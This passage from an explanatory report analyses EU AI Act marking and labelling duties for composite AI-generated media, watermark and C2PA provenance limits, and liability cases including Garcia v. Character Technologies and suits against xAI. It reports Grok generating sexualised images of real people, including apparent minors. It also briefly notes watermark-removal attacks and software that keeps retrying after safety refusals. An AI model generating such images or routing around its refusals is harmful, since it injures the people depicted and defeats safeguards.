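| The pictures in the finished video | Yes | They are part of the final output |
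| The voice-over in the finished video | Yes | Both the video and its sound need marks |

The rule about sound is useful because people can easily separate a soundtrack from its pictures. Someone could take the words "closed today" from the Northgate video and play them in an automated phone call. If only the pictures were marked, anyone who checked that recording would find no mark.

Mixing in material made by people doesn't remove the duty. If the agency adds ten seconds of real footage of the kettle, the finished advert still needs a mark.

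The joining step is harder to classify. Software that only arranges existing content, such as a music playlist, is exempt, and so are minor edits such as small crops and automatic transitions. But under the guidelines, creating a composite video is a substantial change if it alters how people, objects, events or facts appear. Suppose a user uploads the three Northgate parts and asks an AI system to combine them. The system's provider couldn't avoid marking the video by arguing that its software only joined existing files, because the combination creates the false statement.

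Agencies usually send clients a rough cut for approval, and it is unclear whether this draft must be marked. One exemption covers technical business outputs that stay within the provider's and deployer's organisations, but the client is outside both. The exemption for closed production might still apply. Marking the rough cut avoids the question and also helps if somebody leaks it.

A component maker can't rely on the production exemption as confidently as an integrator can. The provider of a hosted image service, for example, doesn't know whether a picture will become part of a video or go straight onto a website. If the service counts as a system, the provider's safest course is to mark every picture.

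### The Code of Practice

The Act requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as this is technically feasible, but it doesn't prescribe a technique. A voluntary Code of Practice, published on 10 June 2026, fills this gap. Six independent experts led the drafting, which involved more than 187 participants, according to the European Commission's web page *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The Commission and a board of national representatives have since judged the Code adequate, so firms that sign it can use it to show compliance. Other firms may use different methods but should expect more questions from regulators.

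The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, requires two layers of marking for most pictures, sound and video. The first is metadata, information stored in the file alongside the content, recording that AI generated or altered it. The provider signs the metadata digitally so that software can detect tampering. The second is an invisible watermark, a pattern embedded in the pixels or sound. The Code requires both because no single technique currently meets all four of the Act's requirements.

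Signatories must also use best efforts to preserve metadata on material that enters their systems. An integrator that turns a marked still into a clip should therefore keep the still's metadata where it can, although it may replace metadata that is no longer accurate. It isn't responsible for marks that other firms added. Its terms or documentation must prohibit customers from deliberately removing metadata marks, much as the FLUX usage policy does.

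The Code encourages model makers to put watermarks into their models and to supply the matching detectors, but both are optional. A small integrator would benefit most, because it may lack the skill to design its own watermark.

An earlier draft of the Code had a rule on synchronising the marks across the different media in a file, but the final version does not. The picture and the voice in a composite video can therefore carry unrelated watermarks from two companies. If someone replaced the generated voice with a recording of a real person, the picture's watermark would still be valid, but it couldn't be used to detect the change.

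Signatories must provide a way to detect each kind of mark they use, and must make it available to the public if the public may see the content. Detectors for one company's watermark generally can't read another's, so a journalist checking a composite advert may have to try several. By 2 February 2027, signatories must adopt a way to connect their detectors. They could use a common access method, a readable signpost in the file that points to the right detector, or a shared detection service.

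The Code has 190 signatories, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*. The European Commission describes about half of them as small and recent companies. Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia have signed the section for providers. Getty Images, Lenovo and Lufthansa are among the signatories of the section for deployers. Dentsu announced in August that it was the first global marketing and advertising holding company to sign.

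Several of the component makers discussed here have signed, but a pipeline can include others that haven't. Signing isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. Until common tests exist, each signatory can measure its marks against internal benchmarks, subject to review by the authorities.

### Records that list the parts

The best-known standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) describes Google's work to adopt the standard alongside its own watermark, SynthID.

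A C2PA manifest is a record containing statements about a file, such as which software created it and how it was later edited. It can also list the file's "ingredients", the other files that went into it. Each ingredient can have its own manifest, so the manifests can form a tree.

For the kettle advert, the image service would sign a manifest for each of the four stills. The video service would sign one for each clip, listing the still as its ingredient. The orchestrating layer would then join the four clips to the voice-over and sign a final manifest listing all five as ingredients. Anyone who opened that manifest could trace each shot back through the video service to the image service.

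The manifest also contains a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. If somebody changes the file, the hash no longer matches and checking software reports the difference. An editing program that supports C2PA therefore writes a new manifest after each change and lists the previous version as an ingredient.

A valid signature shows who signed the record and that the signed content hasn't changed since. The signer chooses what to include, so the record may still be incomplete. An integrator could leave out the company that made the voice, or describe a heavily altered clip as lightly edited.

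EU law doesn't require a list of parts. The European Commission states that providers need not keep a full history of a file. Under the Code, naming the system, the company and the underlying model is optional. Bontcheva and colleagues recommend that a system combine the records of several operations into one marker to keep the metadata simple. An advert made with three firms' models can therefore comply while revealing only that AI was involved, which wouldn't help an investigator find out whose model had made a misleading shot.

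An integrator could still keep fuller production records privately and put only a short manifest in the published file.

### What editing does to the marks

Metadata is easy to lose. Software may leave it out when saving a new copy of a video, and a screenshot or screen recording doesn't copy it. Social networks often discard it when they compress an upload. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with a C2PA record to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description, where few people would look.

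A watermark can survive when the metadata is gone, because it is part of the picture or sound. The Code lists ordinary changes that a signatory's marks should withstand:

| Kind of change | Pictures and video | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the values of pixels or samples | Compression, filtering, screenshots | Compression, noise removal, voice enhancement |
| Moving them in space or time | Cropping, rotation, resizing, mirroring | Changing the speed or pitch |
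| Leaving digital form and returning | Printing and scanning, filming a screen | Playing through a speaker and recording again |

Signatories also have to test their marks against deliberate attacks, such as removing a mark or copying it onto other content, but the Code sets no minimum detection rate for any of these tests. Two integrators could both call their watermarks robust after testing them against very different amounts of compression.

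Regeneration, one of the attacks on the Code's list, is also a normal step in a pipeline. An attacker regenerates a picture by passing it through another generative model, which generates new pixels and may lose the watermark. A video model does the same when it turns a still into a clip, so the image company's watermark could disappear without anyone trying to remove it. A voice watermark could also be lost when the orchestrating layer stretches the voice to fit a shot and mixes it with music.

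The safest approach is therefore to watermark the finished work, then test the exact file the customer will receive. Marks from component makers are useful as a backup, particularly if someone later extracts one shot or the soundtrack.

No current watermark is secure against a determined attacker. In 2025, Kassis and Hengartner at the University of Waterloo presented UnMarker, which removes watermarks from pictures without access to the detector. It cut detection rates to 43% at most, even for watermarks built into a picture's overall structure. These results concern still pictures, and newer watermarks may do better. But a fraudster with open weights would find it easier to delete the code that adds the watermark.

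### When a composite work needs a label

The deployer can't rely on machine-readable marks to inform the audience, and has to decide whether the finished work is a deepfake. The European Commission wants deployers to judge the content as a whole, including its message, context and likely audience. A deployer's good intentions don't affect whether the work counts as a deepfake.

This approach can catch a false impression created by the combination, such as the cut from cold to boiling water that makes the kettle seem to boil instantly. The guidelines treat a generated product picture as a deepfake if it can mislead people about the product's appearance, characteristics or use, and the same reasoning should apply to the sequence.

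The Commission's other advertising examples are also useful:

- **A real car against a generated background:** not a deepfake, as long as the advert doesn't mislead people about the car.
- **A generated product that looks better than the real one:** a deepfake.
- **A celebrity influencer in a generated video:** a deepfake.
- **Mice arguing about cheese:** not a deepfake, because nobody would believe it.

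The kettle advert could need a label even if it shows the kettle correctly, because it contains a realistic generated woman. The guidelines extend "existing" people to those who could plausibly exist, so she doesn't have to resemble anyone in particular. A court might narrow this broad reading.

A lighter rule covers deepfakes in works that are evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional. For example, a film-maker may put the notice in the credits or accompanying description, as long as people receive it by the time they first see the deepfake. Some adverts may qualify, but purely commercial content does not. If a work is partly creative and partly informative, the normal rule applies.

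Signatories to the Code use an icon with the letters "AI", such as the free one the EU provides. In an ordinary video, the icon must appear at the beginning and after any interruption, and at regular intervals where possible. For a 30-second advert, leaving it on screen throughout is probably simplest. Audio-only content needs a short spoken notice at the start.

The labelling duty has a large gap for private users. Someone who makes a deepfake for purely personal, non-professional reasons isn't a deployer, even if they post it on social media. If a private citizen made the Northgate video for such reasons, Article 50 wouldn't require them to label it. The provider would still have to mark it, but voters would learn that the video was AI-generated only if they used a detector or the platform displayed the result.

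### An agency that combines three firms' models

Suppose a kettle manufacturer hires an advertising agency that put its own production tool into service in September 2026. The tool runs an image model that the agency downloaded, and calls one company's hosted speech service and another company's hosted video service. A freelance editor operates the tool, and the finished advert appears on television and on a social network. All the firms are in the EU.

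| Party | Role under Article 50 | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Provider and deployer | Mark the finished advert, and label it if it is a deepfake |
| Maker of the downloaded image model | None for the bare model | Nothing, but the Commission encourages it to build in marking |
| Speech and video companies | Providers, if their services count as systems | Mark the speech and clips they supply |
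| Freelance editor | Not a separate deployer | Nothing separately, as the agency remains responsible |
| Kettle manufacturer | None, if it merely commissions the advert | Nothing |
| Television channel and social network | None, if they only show the advert | Nothing, but the Commission encourages them to preserve marks and labels |

The agency is a provider even though it has never sold the tool. In an example from the European Commission, a company that develops a generative system in-house and uses it to make deepfakes is both provider and deployer. The agency had no extra time to comply because its tool entered service after 2 August.

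Whether the manufacturer is a deployer depends on how much control it has over the use of AI. In the Commission's example, a company that commissions an advert without deciding whether or how the agency uses AI isn't a deployer. A manufacturer that only approved the finished film probably wouldn't be one either. If it told the agency to clone its chief executive's voice and supervised how the agency used the speech service, it could become a deployer too. A brief that only asks for AI to keep the cost down is harder to classify.

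The agency has to add new metadata and watermarks to the final picture and sound, check that a detector can find them, and make that detector available to the public. It can't rely on marks from the tools it used. The downloaded image model adds none, though this doesn't matter if the stills stay inside the production process. The agency's editing software discards the signed metadata on the video company's clips, and the speech company's watermark becomes undetectable once the voice is mixed with music.

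The agency then labels the advert with the AI icon because the advert contains a realistic generated woman. The television channel might cover the icon with its own logo, so the agency should agree on the icon's position with the channel in advance. Under the guidelines, deployers should take proportionate steps of this kind, for example through contracts with distributors.

The duties would be divided differently if the agency used another company's finished tool without modifying it. That company would be the provider and would have to mark the advert, while the agency would be responsible only for the label. An agency that builds its own pipeline takes on a duty it could have left to a supplier, so it should include the cost of marking and detection when it compares the two options.

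### What a mark cannot tell people

Marks and labels show where content came from, not whether it is true. Bontcheva and colleagues make this point about labels. The Northgate video could carry two watermarks, a complete C2PA record and a clear AI icon, and voters might still believe the polling station was closed. They could reasonably assume the icon referred only to the picture of the school.

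An election office that used the same tools to announce a real closure would often have to add the same icon, so the label can't help voters tell the true notice from the false one. For that, they need to know who issued the notice, and providers don't have to include that in the mark.

A missing mark is also hard to interpret. An unmarked video may be a genuine recording, but it may also have lost its marks in editing, date from before August, or come from a downloaded model with its watermark switched off. If people expect marks on everything AI makes, they may trust an unmarked video more than they should.

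Marking has no effect on whether content is legal. The European Commission tells platforms to judge a reported deepfake under the ordinary rules for that kind of content, whether or not it has a label. Marking every image correctly also doesn't exempt a provider from the Act's ban on systems that generate intimate images without consent.

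## Bans and liability when the output does harm

A video can carry every mark that Article 50 requires and still injure or humiliate someone, who must then rely on other kinds of law. Liability rules determine who pays for harm, and bans stop firms from offering certain products. The main cases so far concern the output of one model, not a work assembled from several, but they are still useful because most involve one firm's model inside another firm's product.

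### When the supplier of a part is liable

Suppose a kettle's thermostat sticks, the kettle boils dry and the kitchen catches fire. The kettle's manufacturer would usually be liable, and the company that made the thermostat might be liable too. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of American law that many US courts consult, gives two rules for component suppliers:

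- **Defective part:** the supplier is liable if the component itself is defective and the defect causes the harm.
- **Participation:** the supplier is liable if it takes a substantial part in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

A kettle thermostat that sticks is a defective part. If the thermostat works but the kettle's designers put it too far from the water, the thermostat's supplier is liable only if it participated substantially in that design. Selling a sound part does not make a supplier liable, because every supplier would then have to become an expert in its customers' products.

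Under these rules, the integrator would be liable for most harm caused by the combined output. The image model that drew Northgate Primary School worked properly, so its maker would be liable only if it had helped to design the integrator's product. Providing ordinary API access and technical support probably wouldn't count as helping with the design. A speech service that lets anyone clone a voice without consent is easier to describe as a defective part.

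The participation rule gives model makers a reason not to help integrators, though. A maker that sends engineers to help is more exposed to a lawsuit than one that sells access and asks no questions, even if the engineers make most products safer.

### Google and Character.AI

A federal court in Florida considered a component maker's liability in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Character.AI is an app in which people text with invented characters. Sewell Setzer, who was 14, became attached to a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones* and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its founders and Google.

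Google did not run the app, but the two companies had close ties. Character.AI's technology originated at Google, which later licensed it from the new company and hired back key engineers. On 21 May 2025, the judge let most of the case proceed, including the claim that Google was liable as a component maker. Eric Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a law professor's commentary on the ruling, lists the allegations that supported this claim:

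- Google invented the underlying model and first built it.
- Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design.
- Google substantially participated in integrating its models into the app.
- Google gave Character Technologies access to its cloud computing.
- The integration of the language model made the app defective and caused the death.

The allegations about integration closely follow the participation rule. They describe a much closer relationship than a typical API supplier has with its customer.

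The judge also let Garcia argue that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. Google had decided in 2021 not to launch the model, and its employees had allegedly warned that users might read too much meaning into the text. The judge thought this could support an inference that Google knew the later product was defective. Goldman points out that Google had not yet been able to present evidence about what either company changed after 2021.

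Google denied responsibility, saying that it was entirely separate from Character.AI and had not created, designed or managed the app or any component of it. No court went on to test that denial, because Garcia and the defendants agreed to settle in January 2026 on undisclosed terms.

When a defendant asks a US court to dismiss a case at the start, the judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a claim. The ruling therefore gives little indication of whether Google was liable. It was also one trial court's decision about a text chatbot, and other courts do not have to follow it.

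Goldman worried that the reasoning could make any model maker strictly liable for harm from other companies' products, and that makers might respond by offering only their own products. That would seriously hurt small integrators. But the judge relied on specific allegations about Google's part in the design, and an integrator that buys access on standard terms would struggle to make similar allegations about its supplier.

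Another part of the ruling may matter more for composite media. The judge treated Character.AI as a product only where the claims concerned defects in the app, such as missing age checks, rather than the ideas or expressions within it. Goldman calls this distinction illusory because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. If other courts adopt it, it could decide which claims succeed. They would treat a claim that orchestrating software kept retrying after safety refusals as one about the app's design, and a claim that the Northgate video was false as one about expression.

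### An app between xAI and its alleged victims

In March 2026, three teenagers from Tennessee sued Elon Musk's company xAI in federal court in California. According to NHPR's *Tennessee teens sue Elon Musk's xAI over AI-generated child sexual abuse material* (2026), they allege that a man they did not publicly name used an app to turn ordinary photographs of them into sexual images and videos that depicted them as minors. He had collected the photographs from a yearbook and social media, and one teenager had sent him some herself.

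The man did not use xAI's chatbot Grok or the social network X. Citing law enforcement, the complaint claims that the app, which it also leaves unnamed, relied on xAI's model. It accuses xAI of deliberately licensing its technology to app makers, often outside the United States, so that the company "could attempt to outsource the liability".

Yona, in *Tennessee Teens Bring Class-Action Suit Against Elon Musk and xAI*, counts 13 claims, including negligence and defective design. The plaintiffs want $150,000 per victim for each violation, and they want to represent everyone in the United States whose childhood pictures Grok altered in this way. Their lawyers estimate that this group numbers in the thousands. With 2,000 members and one violation each, the claim would come to $300 million.

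Lieff Cabraser, one of the two law firms that brought the case, says the complaint also alleges that the licensed apps used xAI's own servers. If true, this could be the most important fact in the case, because xAI could have filtered every request and result even though another firm had built the app. A developer that had only published its model's weights could not have done this.

The alleged harm was complete once the model produced its output, so xAI would not have needed to know what the app's user planned to do next. The plaintiffs can therefore argue that the component itself was defective, without showing that xAI helped to design the app. This is also the kind of harm that the maker can usually prevent most easily.

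The app's maker could also be liable. But a victim may be unable to identify or collect money from the maker of a small foreign app, so a claim against the component maker may be the only practical one.

Yona writes that the man used Grok's "Spicy Mode" through the third-party app, while NHPR reports that he did not use the chatbot. The difference could matter because the complaint relies partly on Grok's standing instructions, which allegedly included assuming "good intent" when users mentioned words such as "teenage" or "girl". If the app sent its own instructions to the model instead, those allegations would do little to explain how these images were made. The plaintiffs would then have to focus on safeguards in the model or on xAI's servers.

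xAI did not respond when NPR, the national radio network whose report NHPR republished, asked for comment. The allegations remain unproved. The rulings that Law360, a legal news service, reports come from a separate proposed class action by women who say Grok produced sexual deepfakes of them. Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* covers a decision to let the women sue without revealing their names. In Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*, a judge declined to pause their case or move it to Texas. Neither decision settles whether xAI is liable.

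xAI has also tried to use its contracts. It sued Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, after she brought a case in New York over AI images of her on X. Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On* reports its argument that she broke the terms of service by suing there. An argument of this kind would be much weaker against the Tennessee teenagers, because somebody else used the app to make the images.

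### Pictures from xAI's own products

The Tennessee case followed an international outcry over images that Grok made directly for users of X. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users asked the chatbot to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. The centre extrapolated from a sample, and it counted images of people in swimwear or underwear as sexualised, so the total includes many images that would be legal in most countries.

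Musk responded by emphasising users' responsibility, saying anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. X limited image generation to paying subscribers, and in mid-January it said it had stopped all users from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

In this episode, xAI made the model, ran the chatbot and owned the platform that published the pictures. Regulators and victims knew which company to approach, and xAI could change all three itself. In the Tennessee case, the victims first had to find out whose model an unfamiliar app was using. A restriction in Grok would have protected them only if xAI had also applied it to requests from its licensees.

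### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU has written component liability into law. Its new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, covers products that firms place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, although a substantial modification can bring them under the new one.

The Directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. Liability is strict, so an injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

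A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people can be expected to use the product and how other products might affect it. An integrator therefore can't defend an unsafe pipeline by showing that each model worked well alone.

The maker of the whole product is liable for its defects, including those that come from a component. The maker of the component is also liable if the component was defective, became part of the product with the manufacturer's consent, and made the product defective. A model that the integrator calls through an interface can count as a component.

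Suppose an integrator sells an app that makes personalised cartoons with another firm's video model. One cartoon flashes rapidly, and a viewer with epilepsy has a seizure that costs them €90,000 in medical bills and lost earnings.

If the video model itself produced the flashing clip, both firms could be jointly and severally liable, meaning the viewer could claim the full €90,000 from either. If the integrator paid, it could seek a contribution from the model's maker under national law. A court that held the maker two-thirds responsible would award the integrator €60,000. If the maker had gone bankrupt, the integrator would bear the whole loss, but the viewer would still receive full compensation.

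Suppose instead that the model made several steady clips, some bright and some dark, and the orchestrating layer cut between them many times a second. Each clip is safe alone, so this is composed harm, and the integrator would probably be solely liable. Even if a court found the model defective, its maker would have a defence if it could prove that the problem came from the app's design or the integrator's instructions.

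Under the Directive, firms can't use a contract to limit what they owe an injured person, whatever their licence terms say about indemnities, but they can divide the cost among themselves. The Directive specifically lets an integrator agree not to seek recourse against a micro or small company that supplied a software component. A small model maker should ask for this term, because one large claim could put it out of business.

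How the cost is shared could depend on the records firms keep. A court can order a firm to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that a product was defective if the firm refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. An integrator that kept no logs would have trouble rebutting such a presumption or showing that the video model's maker should pay part of the damages.

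The Directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. An integrator that builds a paid app on a hobbyist's open model is liable for defects in that model and has no claim against the hobbyist under the Directive.

### Harms outside the Directive

The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property that people use only for professional purposes and data that they use even partly for professional purposes. Financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination don't create a claim by themselves.

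| Harm | Does the Directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A seizure caused by a flashing cartoon | Probably |
| A vote lost because of the Northgate video | No |
| An unauthorised copy of the mayor's voice | No, unless it causes medically recognised psychological harm |
| Sales the kettle firm loses because of a bad advert | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| A burn suffered by someone who copies the kettle advert | Uncertain |

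The burned viewer has suffered a physical injury, but the Directive does not treat information as a product, and its introductory text says that product liability should not apply to the content of media files. The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result in 2021 under the 1985 law. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was hurt. The court held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

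An advert that shows a dangerous way to fill a kettle is similar. The viewer could argue that the software which made the advert was defective, or that the kettle was defective because the advert gave people a false idea of how to use it safely. Neither argument is certain to succeed. The flashing cartoon is a stronger case because the light causes the injury, whatever the cartoon is about.

People whose harm falls outside the Directive have to rely on national laws on negligence, privacy or the right to one's own image. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. The rules on most of the harms that make composite media worrying, such as deception and impersonation, therefore still differ between EU countries.

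### The EU ban on intimate images without consent

For two kinds of harm, the EU now goes further than compensation. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) added a ban to the AI Act that took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that generate or alter:

- realistic images, video or sound of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent
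- child sexual abuse material.

For providers, the ban covers only two kinds of system. The first is a system intended to produce such material. The second is a system that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards, where the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and users could get it without significant technical changes.

Most integrators need to worry about the safeguards, since few would design a product for this purpose. The regulation's introductory text mentions filtering training data, training models to refuse, checking prompts and outputs, and providing ways to detect and report abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and can be shown to prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. The provider also has to consider foreseeable ways around them and respond to reports of misuse. The regulation sets no minimum recall, so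 two firms could reasonably disagree about whether a filter that catches 95% of attempts is adequate.

This test applies to the whole system, so it can cover harm that comes from combining components. Suppose an integrator combines a model that generates nude images of fictional adults with a face-editing tool. Each component has lawful uses. If customers could easily use the combined product to make intimate images of real people, the integrator would need safeguards for it, even if both component makers had acted lawfully.

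The ban is narrower for deployers, who breach it only if they use a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material. An advertising agency whose software unexpectedly produced one such frame would not be in breach, although the software's provider might be.

| Party | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|
| Component maker that publishes only weights | Probably not, because the ban refers to systems |
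| Component maker that offers a complete image generator | Yes, if that is the purpose or the safeguards are inadequate |
| Integrator | Yes, on the same conditions |
| Professional user | Only if it uses the system to make such material on purpose |
| Private user | Generally not, because personal use does not make someone a deployer, but criminal law may apply |

How the ban applies to open models is less clear than the table suggests. The regulation's introductory text mentions open-source releases when explaining which corrective measures a provider can reasonably take, so the ban can cover at least some open-source systems. The text also says the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate images. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and will accept comments until 8 January 2027.

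Several exceptions protect ordinary work. The ban on intimate images excludes cartoonish depictions, nude figures who are not identifiable people, and realistic pictures that reveal no intimate parts. It also excludes changes to the background or brightness of an existing intimate image, as long as they expose nothing more. National law can permit authorised testing of whether a system complies with the ban on child abuse material, which matters to firms that need to know whether their safeguards work.

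A company may still sell a system intended for intimate images if the people depicted consent, but it has to provide a reliable way to collect that consent and demonstrate it later. The tick-box that Consumer Reports found at several voice-cloning companies records only what the user claims about someone else, so it would be a poor way to meet this requirement.

The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. As with marking, small and medium-sized firms face the lower of the two, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). An integrator with a turnover of €400,000 could therefore be fined at most €28,000, which may not deter a firm that expects to earn more from the banned images.

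The choice of model also affects which authority investigates. As with marking, the AI Office would supervise Grok, because xAI makes both the model and the chatbot, while a national authority would normally supervise a small firm's app that ran on a licensed xAI model. The AI Office also supervises the system when another company in the provider's group made the model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Some countries may not be ready to enforce the ban. ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools in one stroke* (2026) cites a report that only eight member states had named the relevant authorities by June.

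People can complain to an authority or go directly to court. The ban also leaves victims free to use national laws that protect their image, privacy and dignity.

On the day the ban took effect, the European Commission used a separate law on digital services to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep such apps from spreading. App stores and search engines make neither the model nor the app, but they can cut off most of an app's customers at once, which is useful when the firm behind the app is hard to find.

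### Ultraman in Guangzhou

A Chinese court has decided a case against a company that offered another firm's model. The company ran a website where paying users could chat with an AI and generate pictures. When users asked for Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, the site produced recognisable pictures of him. The character's Chinese licence holder sued for copyright infringement.

The website's operator said it had not trained the image model but called another provider's system through an interface. In February 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court still held it liable for infringing the rights to copy and adapt the character. The court found that the operator had not taken reasonable care, because it had no complaints procedure, did not warn users about infringing other people's rights, and did not label its pictures as AI-generated.

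The court ordered the operator to pay 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) and to stop ordinary prompts from producing Ultraman, through measures such as keyword filtering. But it refused to order the removal of Ultraman pictures from the training data, because the operator had not trained the model.

The court divided the work sensibly. It required the operator to do what it could at its own layer and did not demand a repair that only the component maker could make. But the model's maker was not a defendant, so the ruling doesn't establish whether it would also have been liable. Keyword filtering is also a limited remedy, since a user could describe a silver and red giant without typing the character's name.

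### The cloned Biden calls

US penalties over a cloned voice fell on different layers. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received automated calls that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them to save their vote for November. The political consultant Steve Kramer arranged the calls and paid a magician $150 to make the recording, reportedly with ElevenLabs' voice-cloning software.

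The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone services, fined Kramer $6 million because the calls displayed another person's telephone number. Lingo Telecom, which transmitted them, agreed to pay $1 million. Without checking properly, Lingo had given the calls the highest level of caller verification, which certifies to other phone companies that the caller has a right to use the number. The settlement also requires Lingo to find out more about its customers and the companies that send it calls.

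Neither penalty depended on who had made the speech model. ElevenLabs suspended the account behind the recording, but the commission did not fine the company. The commission had authority over false caller information and telephone companies, so it acted against the firms and people under that authority. A New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of state criminal charges in June 2025, which shows how much the result can depend on the law the authorities use.

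Like the Northgate video, the calls could lead people to stay at home on election day. But if someone posted the video online, there would be no telephone number to falsify and no telephone company to penalise. A prosecutor would need an election law that covered the false statement, and the platform's duties would come from different rules.

### Who has to answer under each case and law

| Case or law | Layer held responsible | Reason | Status |
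|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, US | App company and, as an alleged component maker, Google | Google's alleged part in building and integrating the model | Judge let the claims proceed in May 2025; parties agreed to settle in January 2026 |
| Tennessee teenagers' suit against xAI, US | Component maker, according to the plaintiffs | Alleged licensing of a model without adequate safeguards | Filed in March 2026; allegations unproved |
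| Women's suit over Grok images, US | xAI as both maker and integrator, according to the plaintiffs | Sexual deepfakes from xAI's own product | Continuing; the reported rulings are procedural |
| Product Liability Directive, EU | Integrator, and the component maker if its part is defective | Strict liability for unsafe products | Covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| AI Act ban, EU | Provider of the system, and any deployer that makes the material on purpose | Forbidden purpose, or foreseeable output without adequate safeguards | In effect since 2 December 2026 |
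| Ultraman, China | Integrator | Infringing pictures and a lack of reasonable care | Decided in February 2024 |
| Cloned Biden calls, US | User and telephone company | False caller information and poor verification | $6 million fine and $1 million settlement, both in 2024 |
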